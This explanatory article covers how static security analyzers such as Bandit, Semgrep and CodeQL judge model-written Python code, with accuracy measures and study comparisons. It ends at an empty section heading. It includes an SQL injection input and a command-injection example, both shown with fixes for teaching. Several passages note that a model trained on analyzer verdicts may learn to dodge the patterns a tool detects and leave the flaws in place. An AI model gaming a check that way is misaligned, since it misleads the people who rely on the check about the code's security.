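# How well static security analyzers detect vulnerabilities in model-written code, and what models learn from their verdicts

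## What does a static security analyzer do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A static security analyzer examines source code without running it and reports suspected vulnerabilities. This method is also known as static application security testing, or SAST. Programmers run analyzers in their editors, during code review, and in the automated checks that a change must pass before release. An analyzer needs no working server or test inputs, so it takes less time and effort than methods that execute a program or prove theorems about it.

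Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that large language models, the systems behind coding assistants, write a growing share of test and production code, that this code is often insecure, and that fewer people review it before it is used. Researchers now run static analyzers on model-written code to estimate how insecure it is. They also feed the verdicts back to the models, hoping for safer code. Both uses depend on the accuracy of the verdicts.

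### Rules, alerts and weakness classes

An analyzer uses a set of rules, each describing a code pattern that the rule's writer considers dangerous. When part of a program matches a rule, the analyzer raises an alert, which is a single report that identifies the rule and a line of code. A program is flagged if it has at least one alert and analyzer-clean if it has none, though an analyzer-clean program may still be insecure.

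Most security rules also carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. CWE-78, for instance, is operating-system command injection, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, the example used below. The numbers make it possible to compare tools whose rules have different names. But a tool with a rule for CWE-89 may still miss many SQL injections, because the CWE covers a whole class of mistakes and the rule recognises only certain forms of them.

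Analyzers usually grade their alerts. Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, gives each alert a severity (how bad the problem would be) and a confidence (how likely the alert is to be right). The SQL injection rule in CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, has a severity score of 8.8 and the label "precision: high". That label is a grade given to the rule, not a measurement of its precision on model-written code.

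### Three tools on one function

The function below adapts an example from GitHub's documentation for the CodeQL rule *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*. It uses Django, a Python web framework, to look up a customer by the name in the web address.

```python
def find_customer(request, name):
    with connection.cursor() as cur:
        cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
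        return JsonResponse({"customer": cur.fetchone()})

urlpatterns = [path("customers/<str:name>", find_customer)]
```

The `%` operator pastes the visitor's text into the database query. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, and the site returns another customer's record. The usual fix is to pass the name separately, as a query parameter: `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", [name])`. The database library then treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

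**Bandit** builds an abstract syntax tree for each file and runs small plugins on the tree's nodes, according to PyCQA, the group that maintains it. The tree represents the program as nested constructs. Here, the call to `cur.execute` contains a `%` operation, which contains fixed text and the variable `name`.

The relevant plugin, Bandit's *B608*, searches for text that resembles SQL and is used in a string-building operation, such as `%`, `+` or `.format`. It reports matches with low confidence, which rises to medium if the string is directly inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`, as it is in this function.

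The plugin doesn't check where `name` comes from, so it would raise the same alert if the program took `name` from its own fixed list. Writing `query = "..." % name` on one line and `cur.execute(query)` on the next leaves the vulnerability unchanged but lowers the alert's confidence to low. Researchers often discard low-confidence alerts. Lunghi and colleagues, for example, kept only Bandit alerts with at least medium severity and confidence, a setting that would exclude the B608 alert for the two-line version.

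**Semgrep** compares the program with patterns that themselves look like code. Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax* describes the two main devices. Three dots stand for any sequence of arguments or statements, or for any text inside quotation marks. A name such as `$QUERY`, called a metavariable, stands for any single expression and stores what it matched. Here is a simple illustrative rule for the example, written for Python and modelled on *scala-slick-overrideSql-literal*, a published Semgrep rule for the language Scala.

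```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: $CUR.execute($QUERY, ...)
  - pattern-not: $CUR.execute("...", ...)
```

The rule matches every call to `execute` except those whose query is a fixed string. It matches the vulnerable function, because `"..." % name` is a computed value, but not the repaired version, whose query is fixed. Unlike B608, the rule matches both the one-line and two-line versions of the vulnerable code, since a variable holding a computed query is not a fixed string. Semgrep also propagates constants, so a variable that always holds the same literal text counts as a fixed string.

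Semgrep has a second mode for taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without being made safe. The rule's writer lists the sources (where untrusted data enters), the sinks (the dangerous operations) and the sanitizers (operations that make data safe). According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, the standard product follows tainted data only within one function. Tracing it between functions requires the paid Pro version. Two studies that report results for Semgrep may therefore have used versions that differ in how far they trace tainted data.

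**CodeQL** mostly does this kind of tracing. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* describes three steps. CodeQL first turns the source code into a database containing the syntax tree, a data-flow graph (which values can reach which places) and a control-flow graph (which statements can follow which). For compiled languages, it builds the database by monitoring a normal build, while for Python it reads the source directly. It then runs queries against the database, written in a specialized language called QL, and finally converts the results into alerts on the source code.

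For the function above, the path starts at `name`, which Django fills from the web address because the example's last line registers the function as a page. The path continues through the `%` operation and ends at the argument of `cur.execute`. CodeQL's alert can show each step. If the program called the function only with names from its own fixed list, there would be no untrusted source and so no alert.

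CodeQL raises fewer alerts than Bandit because it requires a complete path, but this also makes a missing alert harder to interpret. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a public GitHub support thread, a user asked why Bandit flagged a function that CodeQL did not. The function built a query around a contract name and returned it as text. A maintainer replied that CodeQL treats building such a string as harmless until user-controlled data inside it reaches a place that executes it. After the user supplied more detail, the maintainer added that CodeQL had no model of DataFrames, the data tables of the Python library pandas, and so could not have followed the data through them. The missing alert might have meant that the code was safe, or that CodeQL could not follow the path through pandas.

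The verdicts below follow from the rules as documented, applied to four versions of the function.

| Version of the query | Really insecure? | Bandit B608 | Semgrep pattern above | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted together inside `execute`, name from the web address | Yes | Alert, medium confidence | Alert | Alert |
| Pasted together one line earlier, name from the web address | Yes | Alert, low confidence | Alert | Alert |
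| Pasted together inside `execute`, name from a fixed list | No | Alert, medium confidence | Alert | No alert |
| Name passed as a query parameter | No | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The repaired function in the last row still gives any customer's record to any visitor who knows the name. If the records are private, that is a serious vulnerability, but a pattern has no dangerous line to match because the flaw is a check the programmer left out. Lunghi and colleagues report that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks, business logic flaws or vulnerabilities that depend on runtime behaviour.

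### Measuring accuracy on 100 programs

To measure an analyzer, a researcher needs a sample of programs, the analyzer's verdict on each, and an independent method for deciding which programs are really insecure. That independent method is the oracle. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, the oracle finds 80 of them insecure, and the analyzer divides them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
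|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Secure | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Five measures describe the result.

- **Base rate** is the share of all programs in the sample that are insecure: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Recall**, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged programs that are insecure: 40 of 50, or 80%.
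- **False-positive rate** is the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags: 10 of 20, or 50%.
- **Discrimination (J)**, known in statistics as Youden's index, is recall minus the false-positive rate: 50% minus 50%, or zero.

The analyzer's precision is 80%, which means that 80% of the programs it flags are insecure. This is no better than picking programs at random, because 80% of all programs in the sample are insecure. The analyzer's flags carry no information about security, since it flags half of the insecure programs and half of the secure ones. Tossing a coin for each program would, on average, produce the same table.

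A second analyzer might flag the same 40 insecure programs but only 2 of the 20 secure ones. Its precision would be 40 out of 42, or about 95%, its false-positive rate would be 10%, and J would be 0.40. This tool would be useful on this sample and the first is worthless, but their precision scores of 95% and 80% make the difference look modest.

The relation between the measures is exact:

precision − base rate = base rate × (1 − base rate) × J ÷ share of programs flagged

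Precision exceeds the base rate only when J is above zero, so Lunghi and colleagues compare the two before they call a flag informative. The comparison matters especially in this field because researchers deliberately choose programming tasks likely to elicit vulnerable code, so the base rate in their samples can be far higher than in ordinary software.

Conversely, a low base rate can make a good analyzer look worse than it is. If the better analyzer, still with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10%, checks 100 programs of which only 10 are insecure, it flags 5 of the insecure programs and 9 of the 90 secure ones. Precision falls to 5 out of 14, about 36%, although the tool distinguishes secure from insecure programs as well as before and J is still 0.40. The false-positive rate is also different from one minus precision. In this example, the tool flags 10% of the secure programs,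 while 64% of the programs it flags are secure. Authors use "false positives" loosely for either number, so readers have to check whether the denominator is the number of secure programs or the number of flagged ones.

A J near zero can come from a tool that rarely raises an alert or from one that flags secure and insecure programs at similar rates. Telling them apart requires both recall and the false-positive rate. For example, an analyzer that flagged 4 of the 80 insecure programs in the original sample and none of the secure ones would have perfect precision but a J of only 0.05, because it would miss 95% of the insecure programs. J also gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight, which may not suit a bank that would accept many false alarms to avoid one breach.

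All these figures depend on what the researcher counts. Most studies count whole programs, which inflates recall because an alert about a weak random-number generator can count as a hit on a program whose real flaw is a SQL injection. Broken programs can also distort the figures, since an analyzer may report nothing on code it cannot parse, and a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Lunghi and colleagues therefore compare flags with the oracle only on programs that work.

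### Deciding what is really insecure

No oracle is perfect, and the kinds in use fail in different ways.

Expert reviewers read the code and label it. They can consider the program's purpose and notice a missing permission check that no pattern would match. Their time is expensive, so samples stay small, and competent reviewers differ in how strict they are. For example, they can reasonably disagree about whether a function is insecure if it is dangerous only when another part of the application passes it untrusted text.

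Security tests run a program on malicious inputs and check how it behaves. SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks that Lunghi and colleagues use, has separate tests for functionality and security. Such tests are repeatable and take little computation, but they cover only the attacks their writer thought of. They can also fail a secure program that rejects a bad input in an unexpected way.

Live exploits go further by attacking the running application. BaxBench, a benchmark of web backends, starts each application in a container and tries exploits against it from outside. A successful exploit is about the strongest possible evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety, since a better attacker might succeed or the application might be unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a server that accepts connections only from its own machine blocks every exploit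 in the benchmark without being any more secure, so exploits should be paired with functional tests.

Runtime checks are common for C and C++, where many vulnerabilities are memory errors. The compiler inserts instructions that stop the program when it reads or writes outside the memory allocated to it. These checks locate real errors, but only on paths that some test input executes, and they don't detect SQL injection.

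In formal proof, a researcher states a property mathematically, such as that no array index exceeds the array's length. A solver then searches for an input that violates it. The search covers all inputs within the stated limits, including ones that no tester would try. But the solver checks only properties that someone wrote down, and it may find a violation that requires an input the surrounding application would never supply.

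A language model can also act as the judge. It reads code in context, as an expert does, and costs much less, but it can make errors that are hard to predict. Lunghi and colleagues used such a judge for RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks. To compare its verdicts with human ones, they had two engineers independently label the same 50 programs.

Errors in the oracle distort the analyzer's score. If a set of exploits misses a real vulnerability that the analyzer catches, the correct alert is counted as a false positive. If the oracle's standard of evidence is too low, alerts on harmless code count as correct, which makes the analyzer seem better at identifying insecure programs than it is.

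The oracle must also be independent of the analyzer. In *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023) used Bandit's reports to guide a model's repairs, then measured the repaired code with Bandit and CodeQL. Fewer Bandit alerts after such a procedure show that the model learned to satisfy Bandit, but not necessarily that it fixed the code. CodeQL is a fairer check because it is a different tool, but it is also a static analyzer and shares some of Bandit's limits. Lunghi and colleagues describe the circularity as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

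### How a verdict reaches a model

The simplest way to give a model an analyzer's verdict is to put it in the prompt. In the main example of Alrashedy and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a function that pasted a table name into a query. It then received Bandit's B608 report, which contained the rule, the message and the offending line but no fix, along with a request for solutions. GPT-4 proposed three, including query parameters, although in SQL these normally stand for values and cannot replace a table name. Prompting does not change the model itself, so its next conversation starts without the alert.

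Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers can use an analyzer's verdicts in training in several ways. They can filter the training examples by removing programs that the analyzer flags. They can also use the verdicts to rank two answers to the same task, then train the model to be more likely to produce the clean answer than the flagged one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, the verdict becomes part of a reward (the number that training increases), and whatever the model did in the high-scoring programs becomes more frequent. In their plain forms, these methods use only the verdict, so the model never receives the explanation that an alert in a prompt would contain, and training treats a program that fixes the vulnerability the same as one that merely avoids the pattern the analyzer looks for.

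## How well do CodeQL and Semgrep agree with expert reviewers?

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs. The reviewers judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL flagged about a third of those and Semgrep about half, and both tools also flagged programs the reviewers considered secure.

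### How the reviewers labelled the programs

The programs came from an earlier study, *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025), which used 202 prompts from two public collections, LLMSecEval and SecurityEval. Each prompt describes a task that tends to elicit one particular weakness, its target CWE. The researchers ran every prompt ten times and replaced any output that would not parse, so syntax errors can't explain what the analyzers missed.

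Firouzi and Ghafari used a version of the experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, reviewed existing code for security problems and then rewrote it. They kept the 108 tasks that target a weakness in the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous weakness types, which left 1,080 programs. When GPT-4o's critique named a specific line, function or CWE, 64% of the programs were secure, compared with 56% when it gave only general advice such as "sanitize inputs".

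The self-review probably made the test harder for the analyzers. Bruni and colleagues found that one round of self-review cut the share of programs in which both Semgrep and CodeQL detected the target weakness from 7.4% to 2.6%. GPT-4o had already removed many of the flaws these tools can detect, so they might catch a larger share of the vulnerabilities in first drafts.

The reviewers were a doctoral student and a master's student working under a faculty expert, so "expert" slightly overstates their qualifications. One of them read all 1,080 programs, and the other independently read 108 of those, one for each task. On those 108, their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The labels for the other 972 programs are one person's judgment.

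### What the tools caught

Firouzi and Ghafari published the recall and precision figures in the first three rows below. The values marked with an asterisk are calculated from their figures.

| Rule for flagging a program | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL raises an alert | 0.34 | 0.67 | 11%* | 0.23* |
| Semgrep raises an alert | 0.54 | 0.52 | 32%* | 0.22* |
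| Both raise an alert | 0.30 | 0.76 | 6%* | 0.24* |
| At least one raises an alert | 0.58* | 0.50* | 37%* | 0.21* |

The false-positive rates can be calculated from the base rate, recall and precision. If 39% of the 1,080 programs are vulnerable, about 421 are vulnerable and 659 are secure. With a recall of 0.34, CodeQL flagged about 143 of the vulnerable programs. These were 67% of all the programs it flagged, so it flagged about 214 in total, including 71 secure ones. Its false-positive rate is therefore 71 out of 659, or 11%. The same calculation for Semgrep gives 227 vulnerable and 210 secure programs flagged, and a false-positive rate of 32%.

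The two tools are about equally poor at separating vulnerable from secure programs. CodeQL's precision is higher mainly because it flags half as many programs. A developer who has time to check only a few alerts would prefer CodeQL, and one who wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible would prefer Semgrep. The small difference in J is not meaningful, especially since the 1,080 programs are ten attempts at each of 108 tasks. If a rule misses a flaw in one attempt, it will probably miss it in several of the others, so the sample holds less information than 1,080 independent programs would.

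The alerts are still somewhat informative here. Precision exceeds the 39% base rate by 28 percentage points for CodeQL and 13 for Semgrep. Lunghi and colleagues, who used tests, exploits and a model as judge instead of human reviewers, found that flags were barely better than chance.

Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.26 between CodeQL and the labels and about 0.22 between Semgrep and the labels. By comparison, kappa between the two reviewers was 0.94.

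### Matching totals, different programs

Semgrep left 60% of the programs unflagged, and the reviewers labelled 61% of all the programs secure. These totals don't show whether the unflagged programs were the ones the reviewers labelled secure, so on their own they could make Semgrep seem more accurate than it was.

The totals match because Semgrep's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It missed about 194 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones, so its count of insecure programs is off by only 16 even though about 404 individual verdicts are wrong. CodeQL's errors don't cancel out. It missed 278 vulnerable programs and flagged only 71 secure ones, leaving 80% of the sample unflagged.

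This is a problem for any study that reports only the share of model-written programs an analyzer flags, because a plausible share doesn't show that the analyzer flagged the right programs. How closely false positives and missed vulnerabilities cancel out also depends on the share of programs that are vulnerable. With the same recall and false-positive rate, Semgrep would flag about 34% of programs in a sample where 10% were vulnerable.

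Firouzi and Ghafari state that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers' labels, but these figures are inconsistent with their table of recall and precision. The table implies about 68% agreement for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep, which reverses the order of the tools. Rounding can't explain the difference, and the stated figures don't match the tools' precision either.

The table is probably the better guide, because its figures reproduce the shares of programs that the tools flagged, 20% and 40%. The discrepancy matters because, if the stated agreement and the flagged shares were both right, J would be about 0.09 for CodeQL and 0.27 for Semgrep, and CodeQL would look close to useless on this sample. The agreement is unimpressive in both versions, since a tool that called every program secure would agree with the reviewers 61% of the time.

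### Only one weakness per program

The reviewers checked each program only for the CWE that its task targets. A program from a SQL injection task counts as secure if its queries are safe, even if it also contains a hardcoded password.

This can make the analyzers look worse than they are. If Semgrep reports the password, the alert is correct but counts as a false positive because the program is labelled secure. Firouzi and Ghafari note that both tools often reported weaknesses other than the target, and that nobody knows how many of these reports were valid.

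The limit can also make the analyzers look better if an alert about the password counts as a hit on a program whose queries are vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari don't say whether an alert had to name the target, but the earlier scans by Bruni and colleagues suggest that it didn't. In those scans, both tools reported the target, or a closely related CWE, in about 53 (2.6%) of 2,020 self-reviewed programs. In the later study, both tools flagged about 166 of 1,080 programs. If that study used the same scans or very similar ones, at least two-thirds of the joint flags would involve an alert about something else, even if all 53 programs were among the 166.

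If that is right, the two tools together identified the target vulnerability in at most 53 of the 421 vulnerable programs (13%), so their combined recall of 0.30 is much too high.

### Running both tools

Researchers often use two analyzers to compensate for the weaknesses of each. They can count a program as insecure when either tool flags it, which should catch more vulnerabilities, or only when both do, which should reduce false alarms.

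Firouzi and Ghafari label their third row "Both (agreement)". If this means that both tools flagged the program, the sample divides into four groups. The group counts are calculated from rounded figures, and the count for the small CodeQL-only group is the least certain.

| Verdict | Vulnerable | Secure | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools flag the program | 126 | 40 | 76% |
| Only Semgrep flags it | 101 | 170 | 37% |
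| Only CodeQL flags it | 17 | 31 | 35% |
| Neither flags it | 177 | 418 | 30% |

Nearly all the useful information is in the first row. A program that only Semgrep flags has a 37% chance of being vulnerable, slightly below the 39% for a program picked at random from the sample. A program that neither tool flags still has a 30% chance of being vulnerable. One flaw that both tools missed was an open redirect that GPT-4o produced repeatedly.

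Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches about 17 more vulnerable programs but raises 31 more false alarms. Recall rises from 0.54 to 0.58, so the two tools together still miss 42% of the vulnerable programs. Requiring both tools to flag a program gives the best precision in the study, 0.76, but misses 70% of the vulnerable programs. J stays between 0.21 and 0.24 under every rule, as the first table shows, so combining the tools changes the balance between misses and false alarms but hardly helps to tell vulnerable programs from secure ones.

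Bruni and colleagues used the strict version as their main measure, counting a program as vulnerable only when both tools reported the target weakness. To test how much this measure could detect, they told GPT-4o to write programs containing the target weakness. Both tools reported it in only 19% of those programs. GPT-4o may have failed to produce some of the vulnerabilities, but it is unlikely to have failed in four out of five programs.

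A second tool can also fail to flag any programs that the first one missed. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 4,152 Python programs written by six models. Bandit flagged all 515 programs that either tool flagged, and Semgrep flagged 363 of them. The experiment had only nine kinds of task, and three of them produced all the flags, so Semgrep might have flagged programs that Bandit missed if the tasks had been more varied.

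### Other comparisons with human labels

*DeVAIC* (2024), an older paper that introduces an analyzer of the same name, tested Bandit, which Firouzi and Ghafari did not. The study gave 125 Python prompts each to Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot. Two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher independently labelled the 500 resulting snippets, disagreeing on about 2% of them, and found 271 vulnerable. The last two columns are again calculated from the reported figures.

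| Tool | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.62 | 0.84 | 14% | 0.48 |
| CodeQL | 0.39 | 0.85 | 8% | 0.31 |
| Semgrep | 0.58 | 0.91 | 7% | 0.51 |

CodeQL's and Semgrep's recall are each within five percentage points of what Firouzi and Ghafari found two years later. Precision is very different, with Semgrep's at 0.91 in this study and 0.52 in theirs.

The labelling probably explains part of the gap. The reviewers for *DeVAIC* looked for any weakness and often found several in one snippet. One short web program that ran visitors' input as code received four CWE numbers, including two for leaving debugging features switched on. With labels like these, an accurate alert about debugging counts as a true positive. The base rate was also higher, at 54%, which raises precision but can't explain why Semgrep's false-positive rate was 7% instead of 32%.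 The snippets were also shorter, came from older models and had not been through a self-review, which may explain some of the rest.

DeVAIC itself scored far better than the established tools, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.97. Meta reported similarly good results for its Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules covering eight programming languages. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand and measured a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.96. They don't say what share of the outputs were insecure, but J would be above 0.7 whether it was 30% or 70%.

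These two results are weak evidence about analyzers in general because in both cases the people who built the detector also designed the test. This is clearest in Meta's case, where Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector over open-source code and turned the places where it raised an alert into prompts. The prompts therefore tend to lead models to write patterns that the rules recognise, and a vulnerability the detector has no rule for would rarely come up. The detector also targets insecure coding practices in general, which is a looser standard than a specific vulnerability.

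General-purpose tools have the opposite problem: they are tested on weaknesses for which they have no rule. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL covered only some of the Top 25 weaknesses it set out to study, and the paper added GPT-4o as another detector. So some of CodeQL's low recall may come from missing rules, which someone could write, rather than from rules that failed.

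Reviewers who read only an analyzer's alerts can find false alarms but not missed vulnerabilities. According to Firouzi and Ghafari, *Discrete Prompt Optimization Using Genetic Algorithm for Secure Python Code Generation* (Tony, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports only a manual review of the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL to discard false ones. *PurpCode* (2025), a project on training models to write safer code, looked for both kinds of error by manually examining the weakness types that CodeQL and another analyzer, CodeGuru, reported most often. CodeQL raised false alarms on its most common findings, and CodeGuru missed fewer vulnerabilities than CodeQL among its own most frequent types. Firouzi and Ghafari point to a different flaw in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024). Four reviewers supplemented CodeQL and Bandit, and a program counted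 as vulnerable if a reviewer or either tool flagged it, so an analyzer's alert could never count as a false alarm.

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran instead read programs without alerts. They sampled 90 from the six kinds of task in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had flagged anything, and judged 24 vulnerable. Most of the flaws were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Those six kinds of task account for roughly 2,800 of the study's programs. If the sample is representative, the tools missed about 740 vulnerable programs there and flagged only 515 programs in the whole study. Their recall would then be at most about 41%, even if every flag were right.

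These two reviewers agreed with each other less than Firouzi and Ghafari's did. They gave the same label to 75 of the 90 programs, for a kappa of 0.62, and every disagreement was about whether a program was secure or vulnerable. One recurring question was whether a salted SHA-256 password hash is good enough without a step that slows guessing, and the answer changes an analyzer's measured accuracy.

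### Comparing models with a flawed tool

Bruni and colleagues accept that analyzers miss many vulnerabilities but argue that they are still good for comparisons. They cite Siddiq and Santos, who compiled SecurityEval and found that two analyzers reported far fewer vulnerabilities than a manual search but preserved the relative difference between two models. On this view, an analyzer that finds only half the vulnerabilities in each of two sets of code still shows which set has more.

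The argument works only if the tool's errors are similar for everything being compared, and the *DeVAIC* results show that they may not be. CodeQL's recall was 0.54 on ChatGPT's snippets and 0.26 on GitHub Copilot's. The published scores imply that the reviewers found about 69 of ChatGPT's 125 snippets and about 71 of Copilot's vulnerable, while CodeQL flagged 43 and 19. Bandit, with 59 and 50, and Semgrep, with 49 and 43, came closer to the reviewers' counts. Copilot had left the import statements out of 39 snippets. The researchers restored them before running the other tools, but Copilot's code may still have been harder for CodeQL to analyze. A study that relied on CodeQL alone would have reported less than half as much insecure code from Copilot as from ChatGPT, although the reviewers found about the same amount from each.

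## How many insecure Python programs do Semgrep and Bandit flag?

Lunghi and colleagues compared Semgrep and Bandit with three oracles and found recall from 4% to 94%, depending mainly on the programming tasks. The analyzers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs on one set of tasks and at least 80% on another. On every set, they flagged secure programs about as often as insecure ones, so J stayed between −0.03 and 0.13 even where recall was high.

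### The models, tasks and oracles

Three open-weight models wrote the programs: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small model specialised in code; Qwen2.5-72B; and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is newer and much larger than the other two. The models received only the task, with no alerts. Each model attempted each task three times, except Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which attempted each task once because repeated runs gave identical output.

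The researchers ran both analyzers on every program, using a fixed set of 225 rules for Semgrep. They counted a program as flagged if Semgrep reported an error or warning or if Bandit raised an alert of at least medium severity.

SecEvalPlus, the first set, has 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 weakness types from the CWE Top 25. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), who created it, report in *Toward Secure Code Generation* that tasks have on average about four functional tests and five security tests. They also wrote a secure and an insecure solution to each task, and checked that the secure one passes every test and the insecure one fails at least one security test.

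To pass the security tests, a program must reject bad input by raising one of the exceptions that the test accepts. In one published task, a function has to list the files in a directory. The insecure solution pastes the directory's name into a shell command, so a name ending in `; rm MyImportantFile.txt` would delete a file. A simpler solution avoids the shell:

```python
def find_files(directory):
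    return sorted(os.listdir(directory))
```

This function isn't vulnerable to command injection because it doesn't run a command, but it would still fail the published tests. If the name is empty, Python raises a `FileNotFoundError` where the test accepts only a `ValueError`, and if the input is `None`, the function lists the current directory and raises nothing. An analyzer would be right not to flag this function, but the oracle would count that as a missed vulnerability.

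The second set, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), uses live exploits. It combines 28 web applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Lunghi and colleagues kept the 84 tasks that call for a single Python file, which are the 28 applications in each of aiohttp, FastAPI and Flask.

Security experts wrote the exploits and refined them by examining sample solutions, partly with the commercial static analyzer Snyk Code. Some exploits send malicious requests to the running application. Others inspect what it leaves behind, for example by trying common passwords against its database. An application counts as insecure if any exploit succeeds.

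RiskyPy, the third set, has 73 tasks covering 18 of the CWE Top 25. Its creators tested candidate tasks on two models and kept a task only if the weaker model could solve it and Bandit or Semgrep flagged the stronger model's solution. RiskyPy relies on a language model, GPT-5.1, rather than on running the programs, to judge whether each one works and whether it contains a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task.

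### Recall, precision and base rate

The table covers working programs only. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Tasks and model | Working programs | Base rate | Share flagged | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SecEvalPlus** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 83.3% | 8% | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 80.0% | 6% | 0.00 |
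| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 2% | 0.02 |
| **BaxBench** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 75% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% | 68.0% | 31% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 36% | −0.03 |
| **RiskyPy** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 70% | 0.10 |
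| Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% | 61.2% | 71% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 86% | 0.08 |

DeepSeek's row for BaxBench is the easiest to interpret, since it has a reasonable number of programs and a strong oracle. These are the counts behind it:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit succeeded | 22 | 46 | 68 |
| No exploit succeeded | 35 | 63 | 98 |
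| Total | 57 | 109 | 166 |

The analyzers flagged 22 of the 68 exploitable applications (32.4%) and 35 of the other 98 (35.7%), which gives a J of −0.03. Picking the same number of applications (57) at random would find about 23 exploitable ones, one more than the analyzers flagged.

Most of these flags probably come from one Semgrep rule, which flags a network address that the BaxBench specification requires. Semgrep flagged 34% of the programs DeepSeek wrote for BaxBench, and a third of the tasks use Flask, which suggests that the rule matches the address only in Flask programs. If so, a flag mainly indicates that the task called for Flask.

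The analyzers flag very few programs on SecEvalPlus. DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs, of which 215 failed a security test. The analyzers flagged nine of those 215 and three of the 132 secure programs, for a recall of 4.2%, a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a J of 0.02.

For DeepSeek, the analyzers' precision of 75% is higher than the base rate of 62%, but it rests on only 12 flagged programs, nine of them insecure. Those 12 programs may cover only four tasks, because the totals would be the same if the analyzers had flagged the same four tasks in each of DeepSeek's three runs and been right about three of them. For the two Qwen models, precision is slightly below the base rate.

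The strict security tests lower the measured recall because they can fail programs like the directory listing above, but they probably don't account for most of the misses. Even if all nine flagged programs are truly insecure, recall would reach 50% only if at most 18 of the 215 programs were truly insecure. Lunghi and colleagues attribute the low recall to the choice of weaknesses, many of which have no code pattern for a rule to match.

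### Why recall is high on RiskyPy

The 80% to 94% recall on RiskyPy is largely due to the benchmark including only tasks for which an analyzer had already flagged one model's solution. Another model attempting the same task will often use the same function, such as `eval`, which runs text as code, or `pickle.loads`, which can run code hidden in a data file. The same rule will then match again, whether or not an attacker could exploit the program.

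Semgrep and Bandit flagged 189 of DeepSeek's 211 working programs, or 89.6%. They flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs, a recall of 93.8%, and 99 of the 115 secure ones, a false-positive rate of 86%. Flagging 189 programs at random would give an expected recall of 89.6%, so the analyzers did only about four percentage points better than chance. Their J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, was 0.08.

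The selection also limits how high J can be. DeepSeek's programs received 189 flags, but only 96 of the programs are insecure, so at least 93 flags fall on secure ones and even a perfect ranking would give a J of 0.19. This ceiling doesn't explain the results for the Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-72B, J could have reached 0.55 with the same number of flags, but it was 0.10.

For DeepSeek, a missing flag was more informative than a flag. The judge found six of the 22 unflagged programs insecure (27%), compared with 45.5% of all working programs. But these 22 programs come from three runs of the same tasks, so they may cover only seven or eight different tasks.

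### Semgrep and Bandit separately

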